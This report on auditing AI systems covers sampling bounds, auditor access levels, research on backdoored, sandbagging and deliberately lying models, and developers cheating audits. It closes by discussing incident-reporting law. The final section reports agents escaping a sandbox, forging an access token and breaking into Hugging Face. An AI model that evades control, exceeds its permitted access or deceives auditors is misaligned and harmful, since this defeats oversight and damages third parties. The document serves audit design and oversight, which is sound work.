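Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

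After 3,000 answers without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the app fails no more than once in 1,000 questions. At that rate, an app that handles ten million conversations a day could still fail 10,000 times a day.

| Clean queries | Upper bound on failure rate | Daily failures still possible at ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
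| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The bound is the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out, not an estimate of the actual rate, which might be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need as many clean answers as the app gives in three days.

In practice the bound is often looser than 3/*n*. If the auditor's 3,000 queries are 300 questions in ten wordings each, answers to the same question will tend to agree. Liu and Yang corrected for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 queries count as about 545 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly one in 180. Grading errors also loosen the bound. If the graders overlook a fifth of all wrong doses, even 3,000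 independent answers with no detected errors support a bound of only one in 800.

A rule that allows no failures can also reject good products. Suppose the app's true failure rate is one in 5,000, five times better than the claim. It would fail at least once in 3,000 queries about 45% of the time, and a single failure raises the upper bound to about one in 630. With 10,000 queries, the auditor could allow up to four failures and still support the claim of fewer than one in 1,000. The same app would pass that test about 95% of the time. Regulators who want a fair test should therefore pay for a larger sample rather than require a perfect score on a small one.

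### Rare and deliberately triggered failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test with hundreds or thousands of queries, while their deployed models process billions a day. They propose a way to extrapolate from the smaller number to the larger. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the hundredth attempt. The researchers therefore measured the probability that each query would produce the harmful behavior, rather than recording a single answer. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular pattern as the sample of queries grew, and they extended the pattern to sample sizes they had not tested.

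When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding what to investigate further, but a forecast of 1% could mean a true figure anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the experiments relied on the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, which an ordinary customer may not be able to see. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones.

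That assumption fails when somebody has planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase or pattern. Suppose an employee has trained the pharmacy's model to reveal customers' records to anyone who types a certain string of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such strings. An auditor who knew the format and tried a million at random would have about a one in 209,000 chance of finding the right one. The 3/*n* bound would still be correct for ordinary customers, who never type the string, but it would not protect them from the employee.

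Casper and colleagues consider black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors and other failures that typical test questions do not trigger. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and so search for dangerous inputs much more efficiently. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, auditors using black-box tests could not reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed.

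### How much access, how many queries, how much computing

Most arguments about auditing concern only access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked how far an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing capacity. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. For each audit, they varied how much internal information the probe received, the number of queries and the size of the probe, and ran every combination 64 times.

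A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's final answer. At the next level, it also received the model's numerical confidence. Each further level added one hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output.

The simplest task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For example, if a lending model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, its gap is 15 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, which sort inputs into two categories, on artificial data with gaps of different sizes. The probe estimated each gap using 4 to 100 queries. With a reasonably large probe, extra queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger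 probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access reduced it by only 1 to 3.

This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference in outputs, which the auditor can already see. The main difficulty is sampling error. If the auditor of the lending model submits 50 applications from each group, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the auditor can't be confident that a gap exists. With 5,000 applications from each group, the margin is about 2 points.

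The other two tasks required the probe to separate good answers from bad ones, and the researchers scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

One of these tasks was to detect substituted answers, where a developer secretly reports the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 more small classifiers and up to 1,400 queries for each. With predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a plausible "yes" looks the same whether or not it is the model's answer to that question. Averaged over all the query budgets, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe also had the model's confidence, by another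 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by another 0.05 with the first. Even with full access, the average score was only about 0.7, which left a good deal of uncertainty.

The remaining task was to detect lies by four openly available language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The models had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it did not otherwise give. Without any hidden layers, the average score was 0.90 with 3,000 labeled transcripts. With one hidden layer, it was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added at most 0.01, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with all 3,000 transcripts.

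| Audit | Models tested | What helped most | Score from final answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairness gap** | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe | Accurate with 100 queries and a large probe |
| **Substituted answers** | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals | About 0.50 |
| **Lies** | Four language models | One hidden layer | 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model |

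The lie detectors worked much less well on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the lie consisted of a model changing its answer under pressure, the scores for Llama and Mistral were no better than chance. More transcripts usually made this problem slightly worse when the probe had hidden layers, possibly because it was learning the peculiarities of the original lies. An auditor rarely knows what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to practice than 0.99.

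Even when a detector has a high AUROC, most of the replies it flags can be honest. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, which is consistent with an AUROC of about 0.96. If one reply in 100 is a lie, then among 10,000 replies the detector will flag 90 lies and 990 honest replies, so only one flagged reply in twelve will be a lie. An auditor could use such a detector to choose transcripts for closer reading, but should not accuse a developer based on its results.

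Goyal and colleagues show convincingly that how much access helps depends on the question, but their exact figures for how much one kind of access can substitute for another may not apply elsewhere. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs. Some of the reported results are the best of 64 runs on the test data, a selection that a working auditor could not make. The researchers trained the lie detectors on transcripts they had already labeled as honest or dishonest, whereas an auditor of a commercial model would first have to establish which of its replies were lies.

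### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need access for more than finding backdoors. An outsider cannot tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or a separate filter blocked it, which matters if someone who stole the model could remove the filter. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, can reveal abilities that a model does not normally display. They also stress what they call outside-the-box access, meaning access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results. These let auditors trace a problem to its source and decide what to test next.

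An experiment in 2025 seemed to support them. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then challenged four teams to identify the objective. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues note that the team limited to an API missed it, while a team with the weights and training data found it.

The experiment had only one model and one API-only team, so differences in skill or luck may explain part of the result. Access to the weights was also only part of the successful teams' advantage. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents attempted the same challenge, and the most useful tools were those for interpreting the model's internals and searching its training data. A law that required access to the training records but not the weights might therefore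 provide some of the benefit. Even with these tools, a single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts, though combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

AuditBench, a much larger test, suggests the opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to admit these behaviors. An AI agent investigated each model repeatedly with different tools and made ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success.

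With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best three toolkits raised this to between 52% and 58%. All three were black-box, and no tool for examining internals did as well overall. The three used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, including ones that made the audited model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation. One audited model, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent made it write users' messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed that clue.

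But the advantage largely disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned the behavior from examples and had the strongest training against confessing to it. The average success rate on these models was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The agent also often failed to use the good evidence it had, so the comparison partly measures its skill with each tool. A better investigator might gain more from access to the model's internals.

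The best black-box tools also require more than a normal customer account may provide. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to conceal facts such as the user's gender. The most effective way to extract the secret was to write the opening words of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. The researchers class this as a black-box method because it uses only text input and output, but they acknowledge that some of their techniques, such as having the model complete a user's message, go beyond standard API access. A developer could offer an auditor "API access" that leaves out these features.

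The evidence does not show that auditors always need a model's weights, or that they can always do without them. Tools for reading internals are still immature, and a skilled investigator with flexible query access can often do better without these tools. Liu and Yang likewise found that loading the weights of two small networks barely improved GPT-6 Astra's description of the networks. An outside investigation can establish that a model has a hidden behavior, but opponents of black-box auditing are right that it gives little assurance when it finds nothing. The AuditBench results suggest that it would usually miss a well-hidden behavior.

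### Questions that need no inside access

An auditor can answer several important questions with an account and enough queries, provided that the developer serves auditors the same model as everyone else:

- How often does a public product make a fairly common mistake?
- Does it treat otherwise identical people differently because of their sex, race or age?
- Does a failure that a customer reported happen again, and how often?
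- Does the product refuse a specified list of dangerous requests?
- Did an update make any of these results better or worse?

Testing from outside would cover most of what customers would want to know before relying on the pharmacy's app. Without seeing any trade secrets, an auditor could measure how often the app recommends a tenfold overdose, compare the answers it gives fluent and less fluent writers, and repeat the test after every update. If the app fails on one in 200 dosing questions, a test of 600 representative questions has about a 95% chance of catching at least one failure.

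To answer other questions, such as which training data caused the overdoses, an auditor needs records but not the model's weights. Inside access matters most when the auditor wants to rule out a backdoor or confirm that an answer came from the model and input in question.

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing capacity together for each audit objective. A fairness audit might need a large allowance of free queries and a sample of realistic inputs. An investigation of hidden behavior should at least let auditors write the start of the model's reply and see the probabilities of its words. As an example of what happens when auditors lack such terms, Uuk's comments on the European rules quote METR's statement that it had "limited access to information" it needed to interpret its evaluation of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025.

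## Catching a developer that behaves differently under audit

An outside test is useful to customers only if the auditor gets the same answers they do. A developer that can tell which queries come from an auditor could answer those carefully and leave the product unchanged. The best-documented example of such cheating comes from the car industry, and outsiders discovered it without seeing the manufacturer's software.

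### Volkswagen's defeat device

American regulators tested new cars in a laboratory on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The tests followed published patterns of speeding up and slowing down. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company's engineers wrote software that recognized these patterns and kept emissions within the limits during the test. On the road, the same software, which American law calls a defeat device, made the emissions controls much less effective. The engineers later added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, because nobody steers on a dynamometer.

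The first evidence came from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). For this study, West Virginia University researchers working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel vehicles and drove them on highways, in cities and in hills. One vehicle emitted 15 to 35 times the federal limit for nitrogen oxides, pollutants linked to asthma attacks. Another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third vehicle met the limit except in the hills.

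The two Volkswagens had passed the standard laboratory test at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator. One of them emitted an average of 0.016 grams per kilometer in the laboratory and 0.26 grams, about 16 times as much, on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. An innocent explanation was hard to find, because the researchers had checked all three vehicles for faults and measured road emissions with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. But they did not identify the cause, and they warned against generalizing from three vehicles. The project award was about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

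Volkswagen took about a year and a half to admit what it had done:

- In March 2014, employees learned of the results. Supervisors decided to hide the defeat device from regulators while appearing to cooperate.
- In October 2014, employees gave CARB false explanations, including driving patterns and technical problems.
- In 2015, regulators threatened not to certify the next year's models, which Volkswagen could not sell without a certificate.
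- On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer.
- On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen formally admitted installing a defeat device.

During this period the company also updated the software in cars already on the road. It told regulators that the update was an improvement, but the update also helped the software recognize tests.

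The road tests showed that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, but finding out why took a regulator with the power to block sales. Even that power did not help when CARB relied on the company's word. In January 2015, CARB refused to approve larger, 3.0-liter engines until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi falsely assured CARB of this in March, and CARB approved the engines the next day. That November, CARB (2015) wrote to Volkswagen that it had since tested two 3.0-liter models with a new screening method as well as the standard cycles. Regulators accused the company of using a second defeat device, and Audi admitted this within three weeks.

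The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected vehicles, $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The agency also added screening for defeat devices to its routine checks.

An AI auditor is in a weaker position than the West Virginia researchers in one respect. The researchers had the cars, and Volkswagen could not watch each measurement and adjust the engine in response. Most frontier models run on the developer's servers, where the developer can read every query before answering it. Models with published weights are more like the cars, because an auditor can run them privately.

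### Meta and the Japanese regulators' searches

A company can do well on a test without special software if it knows what the testers will look for. In December 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in an article reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Japanese regulators were unhappy in 2024 about fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms. They searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements, to see how well the company was dealing with the fraud.

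Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to search the Ad Library for scams. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The documents described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, Meta's own searches found fewer than 100 such advertisements in one week, and none on its last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the compulsory advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared. Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for use in other countries.

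Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the database. It also said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. The first point is fair, since the deleted scams could no longer cheat anyone. But the regulators were using a few searches to judge the whole platform. Once Meta had cleaned up the results of those searches, the searches no longer indicated how many scams remained elsewhere.

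The same thing could happen with an AI model. If an auditor of the pharmacy's app asks the same 500 dosing questions every year, the developer can correct those 500 answers and no others. Auditors should therefore write new questions for each audit and reuse the old ones only to measure change.

### How few answers a developer needs to change

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much cheating it takes to pass a fairness audit. It assumes that the developer leaves its model unchanged but falsifies some of the answers it gives the auditor. The audit measures the gap between two groups, such as the difference in their loan approval rates. The developer passes if the gap is no larger than a tolerance set in advance.

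Suppose the auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from each group, and the gap in approval rates is 0.01 (one percentage point) above the tolerance. Changing one answer moves that group's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so the developer needs to change only two answers. In general, the minimum number is the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group, rounded up. If the smaller group has only 40 applications, one altered answer is enough, so unbalanced audits are easier to cheat.

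The auditor can defend against this with canaries, test queries whose true answers it already knows. If a canary comes back with a different answer, the auditor has caught the alteration. Let *n* be the number of queries, *m* the number of altered answers and *k* the number of canaries. The developer may spot some canaries and leave them alone, so let *q* be the probability that it fails to recognize one. Each canary then has a probability of *qm*/*n* of exposing the cheating, and the probability that at least one does so is:

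1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

With two altered answers out of 400, five canaries and *q* = 0.8, the formula gives about 2%. Reaching 95% would take about 750 canaries, nearly twice the number of queries in the audit.

Larger deceptions are easier to catch. Suppose the law tolerates a gap of five points, and a lending model has the 15-point gap from the earlier example. The developer would have to hide ten points by altering 20 of the 400 answers. Five canaries would catch this about 18% of the time, and 50 would catch it about 87% of the time. A modest number of canaries can therefore deter serious cheating but do little to stop a developer that is just over the limit.

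Godinot and colleagues suggest two ways to get the true answers for canaries: asking people to label them, or putting the same queries to the developer's public service. The second is better for catching a dishonest developer, because it shows whether the auditor and the customers get the same answers. An answer that differs from a human label may simply be the model's mistake. Without some such comparison, an auditor with only black-box access has little evidence to work with, since Goyal and colleagues found that predictions alone do not reveal substituted answers.

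### Hiding the audit questions in a larger set

The developer in this example can get away with two alterations because it knows which 400 queries count. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that keeps this from it:

1. The auditor and developer agree on a large set of candidate queries, for example 2,000.
2. The developer answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code calculated from the full set of answers. The developer cannot change an answer later without the auditor noticing.
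3. The auditor picks 400 of the queries at random and retrieves those answers by a technique called private information retrieval. The auditor encrypts each request so that the developer's server can return the right answer without learning which one it was.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 answers and checks the canaries among them.

The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of 400 queries, which should make the protocol easier for developers to accept. Retrieval is also fast, taking 28 milliseconds per request to a database of about 130 megabytes in the researchers' tests. The main extra work is answering 2,000 queries instead of 400.

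A developer that wants to be sure of passing must now reduce the gap across the whole candidate set. It must also allow for bad luck, because the random 400 could show a larger gap than the 2,000 do. Godinot and colleagues add a safety margin for this:

√(2 ln(4/*δ*) / *n*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *δ* is the risk of failing that the developer will accept, and *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group in the audit. For a 5% risk and 200 applications in each group, the margin is about 0.21. The developer needs to reduce the gap by 0.01 plus this margin, or about 0.22. The smaller group in the candidate set has 1,000 members, so about 220 alterations are enough. With the same five canaries, the chance of detection rises from 2% to about 37%.

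This is a large improvement, but it depends on two assumptions that favor the auditor. One is that the tolerance is at least 0.21, because the developer has to bring the gap down to the tolerance minus 0.21, and a gap can't be smaller than zero. But a tolerance that high would make the audit almost pointless, since the lending model, with its gap of 15 points, would pass without cheating. To bring the margin down from 0.21 to 0.05, the auditor would need about 3,500 applications from each group.

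The other assumption is that the developer insists on 95% certainty. A developer content with roughly even odds could reduce the gap just to the tolerance by altering only about 10 of the 2,000 answers. That is the same fraction as two out of 400, so the chance of detection falls back to 2%. This calculation follows from Godinot and colleagues' formulas, though they do not report it.

Even a cautious developer could probably pass with far fewer than 220 alterations. The researchers proved that 220 is enough, using a conservative margin, but not that it is necessary. If the model approves about half of each group, a standard sampling calculation (again not in the paper) gives about 85 alterations for a 95% chance of passing, and a detection rate of about 16%. The protocol clearly makes cheating harder, but the 37% detection rate is best read as optimistic.

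### Results on real data

Godinot and colleagues also applied their formulas to models trained on three real datasets, on credit card defaults, criminal reoffending (the COMPAS data) and hate speech on Twitter. In each case, they assumed the developer wanted to hide half of its model's gap. The table gives four of their seven comparisons, each with 50 canaries.

| Dataset and groups | Altered in an ordinary audit | Altered with a hidden audit set | Detection, ordinary | Detection, hidden |
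|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS, race** | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| **COMPAS, gender** | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| **Credit cards, gender** | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| **Hate speech, language** | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 2% | 3% |

With only five canaries, the detection rate for COMPAS and race was 11% in an ordinary audit and 21% with the hidden set. The protocol helped least with the hate speech model, where the gap was only 0.008 and the smaller group made up about 8% of the data. A developer could hide half of that gap by changing a handful of answers, and even 50 canaries would almost always miss those changes.

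The models and their gaps were real, but the researchers calculated the alterations and detection rates and did not have anyone try to cheat. The roughly doubled detection rates are also less encouraging than they look, because they come from the developer altering twice as many answers. In all seven comparisons, the tolerance was smaller than the safety margin, so the developer could not reach the intended 80% guarantee of passing. The researchers assumed that it would instead remove the entire gap from the candidate set, compared with half in an ordinary audit. A developer that removed only half the gap in both cases would face the same risk of detection and would pass about half the time.

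Whether a real developer would accept those odds depends on what happens if it fails the audit. A developer that can ask for another audit would find even odds attractive. An authority that uses this protocol should therefore limit repeat audits and treat a failure as a reason to investigate.

Godinot and colleagues call their protocol a proof of concept and acknowledge that the developer still sees the full candidate set of 2,000 queries. The developer could give false answers to those queries and treat everyone else as before. To detect this, an auditor has to approach the developer as a customer.

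### Unannounced purchases through ordinary accounts

In a covert test, the auditor opens ordinary accounts, pays the normal price and doesn't tell the developer about the audit. The developer then has no obvious way to single out the auditor's queries, so the auditor should get the same answers as customers.

Reuters ran a test of this kind on Meta in November 2025. A reporter created ads that promised a return of 10% a week, a sure sign of a scam, and bought space through advertising agencies that worked with Meta's official Chinese partners. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people. An earlier trial without such an agency had confirmed that Meta's systems often shut down suspicious ads immediately. Likewise, an AI audit through one kind of account may reveal little about what other customers experience. Someone testing the pharmacy's model should try the app, the developer's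 own chatbot and the API.

To avoid doing harm, the reporter also had lawyers clear the wording and images in advance, and told people who responded that the offer was too good to be true. An AI auditor should plan for similar risks, particularly when testing whether a model will help with something dangerous.

An auditor's covert accounts have to look like real customers' accounts. A developer would easily notice 3,000 dosing questions from one new account in an afternoon. The same questions would be much harder to spot if they came from 100 accounts, at 30 each over several weeks, mixed with ordinary requests. The auditor also needs to use different payment cards and internet addresses, and to write questions with the kinds of spelling mistakes and missing details that real customers' questions contain.

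The main obstacle to covert testing is legal. Terms of service that forbid safety research would also apply to covert tests, and opening accounts under other names may break further rules. The safe harbour that the California Report recommended would need to cover such accounts explicitly. A statute could allow a public authority to make test purchases and to authorize others to make them. The developer should learn of the test afterwards so that it can challenge the results.

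Covert testing is cheap and hard to evade, and a regulator can start with it before gaining any inside access. But any audit that needs internal models or records has to be announced.

### Comparing audit answers with public ones

An auditor can combine the two approaches by asking similar questions openly and covertly and comparing the results. Testing the Volkswagens in the laboratory and then on the road allowed the same kind of comparison.

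With a simple classifier, which gives the same answer to the same input every time, a single mismatch is suspicious. A language model will often answer the same question differently even when the developer is honest, so the auditor must compare failure rates instead. Suppose the pharmacy's app gives a wrong dose once in 1,000 questions under audit and once in 200 in public use. With 3,000 questions through each channel, the auditor would expect about three failures under audit and 15 in public. If the two versions were the same, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. With 300 questions through each channel, the auditor would expect one or two failures in public and probably none under audit, which is too small a difference to show that the versions differ.

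The public questions should be similar but not identical to the audit questions. Otherwise, a developer could store its false audit answers and repeat them whenever a customer asked the same question. The auditor should also ask both sets over the same few days, because companies change their systems constantly. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarization on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. A difference between the audit and public answers therefore justifies demanding an explanation but does not prove deceit.

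### Version commitments

The developer can make these comparisons easier to interpret by committing to a version. Before the audit, it sends the authority a digest of the model's weights, standing instructions and safety filters, and it records every later change. If the public version behaves differently from the audited one, the authority can check whether a recorded update explains the difference. The digest reveals nothing useful about the weights, so developers have little reason to object.

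A digest proves that a file has not changed, but not that the developer uses that file to answer customers. An inspector at the data center could check this, or the developer could run the model on secure hardware that certifies which software it is running. Godinot and colleagues warn that secure hardware requires trust in its manufacturer and is impractical in many regulatory settings.

A version commitment would not have caught Volkswagen, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory as on the road, and that software detected when a car was being tested. AI models may likewise detect tests and behave differently in them, even if nobody at the developer intended it. A version commitment protects well against a developer that swaps one model for another, but the auditor still needs tests that resemble ordinary use.

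### Penalties for special treatment

American car law has a useful model for banning developers from treating auditors differently. Carmakers had to disclose to the EPA, and justify, every feature that adjusted the emissions controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. A feature that weakened the controls in normal driving could count as a defeat device unless the carmaker had an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage.

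An AI law could similarly require developers to disclose any feature that changes a model's behavior according to who is asking or whether a query resembles a test. Many such features are legitimate. A developer may give approved security researchers a less restricted model, or try a new version on a few customers. The law would allow these features if the developer disclosed them and gave a reason. Failing to disclose a feature would itself be a violation, so the authority would not have to prove why the developer had built it. Audi, for example, admitted that its 3.0-liter engines had three undisclosed features before it conceded that one of them was a defeat device.

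The lower the chance of detection, the larger the penalty must be to deter cheating. Suppose a law applied the EU's maximum fine to falsified audits, so that a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay €600 million. If the developer expected a 2% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be only €12 million, which might be much less than the cost of delaying a launch to fix the model. At a 37% chance, it would be €222 million. Most authorities will find it easier to raise the chance of detection with more canaries and covert tests than to persuade a legislature to multiply the fine.

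## Deciding which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

An audit covers only the period when the auditor is at work, but a model can fail at any time. Outsiders may not hear about a failure unless the law requires the developer to report it. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws.

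Anyone drafting a reporting duty has to decide who reports, which events count, how soon the report is due, who receives it, who else may read it, and the penalty for not reporting. The choice of events probably matters most. In July 2026, one break-in fell below California's threshold but led to a report in Europe.

### The Hugging Face break-in

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran them as agents in a sandbox, a computing environment designed to be isolated from the internet. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 July they began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

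The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to break into its live systems, where they downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. It told Hugging Face the next day and made its role public on 21 July. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

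OpenAI notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

### Why California did not require a report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

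- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

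A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

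The agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face and evaded OpenAI's control, but they injured nobody and fell far short of the threshold for a catastrophe. That leaves the deception clause, the only one that does not require harm. OpenAI's report offers some support for applying it. In late June, agents in the same kind of test had forged an access token, a digital pass, to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. The test was designed to elicit hacking, though not of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so it is debatable whether the exception for tests applies. The state would also have to find that the episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If officials resolved any of these doubts in OpenAI's favor, the company had no duty to report.

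The definition's clause on model weights is also narrow. It would not apply if thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt. The same act's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, under which damage to property is enough.

Or suppose the pharmacy's app tells customers to take the wrong dose and 60 of them die. The developer would probably not have to report the deaths. A dosing error involves no weapon, cyberattack or murder, and the developer could argue that a wrong answer is not a "loss of control", a term the act does not define.

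The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, has the same four clauses almost word for word. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Illinois uses essentially the same definition, and they conclude that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met it.

California's legislators wanted incident reports to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The act's definition of an incident serves that purpose poorly, because three of its four clauses apply only after someone has suffered harm. It may also be slow to change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to this one.

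### Why the EU received one

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms, which DLA Piper (2025) lists:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
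- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident must be reported if it causes even one death, including when the model contributed only indirectly. A fatal overdose caused by the pharmacy's app would therefore probably have to be reported, if the app ran on a model that Article 55 covers.

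It is less clear that the Hugging Face break-in counted as a serious incident, because it arguably caused none of the listed harms, as Fischer and Presta note. The Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. OpenAI had another reason to notify the AI Office, because it has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories have committed to reporting cyber incidents, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

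*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not require one for future incidents. Similar events could escape the duty if, for instance, they caused no harm. In another case, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki but stole nothing and did no measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report even though the lack of harm meant the act set no obvious deadline for one, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out.

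The other possible loophole concerns unreleased models. The Next Web notes that Article 55's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model that led the Hugging Face attack. But the Commission told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Soares also quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, who says that experts have not agreed how far the office's powers reach before a model is released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market in July, its part in the attack could have brought the incident under Article 55. Both possible loopholes could apply if an unreleased model, acting alone, escaped without causing harm.

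OpenAI notified the AI Office of the incident, but Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and began to investigate.

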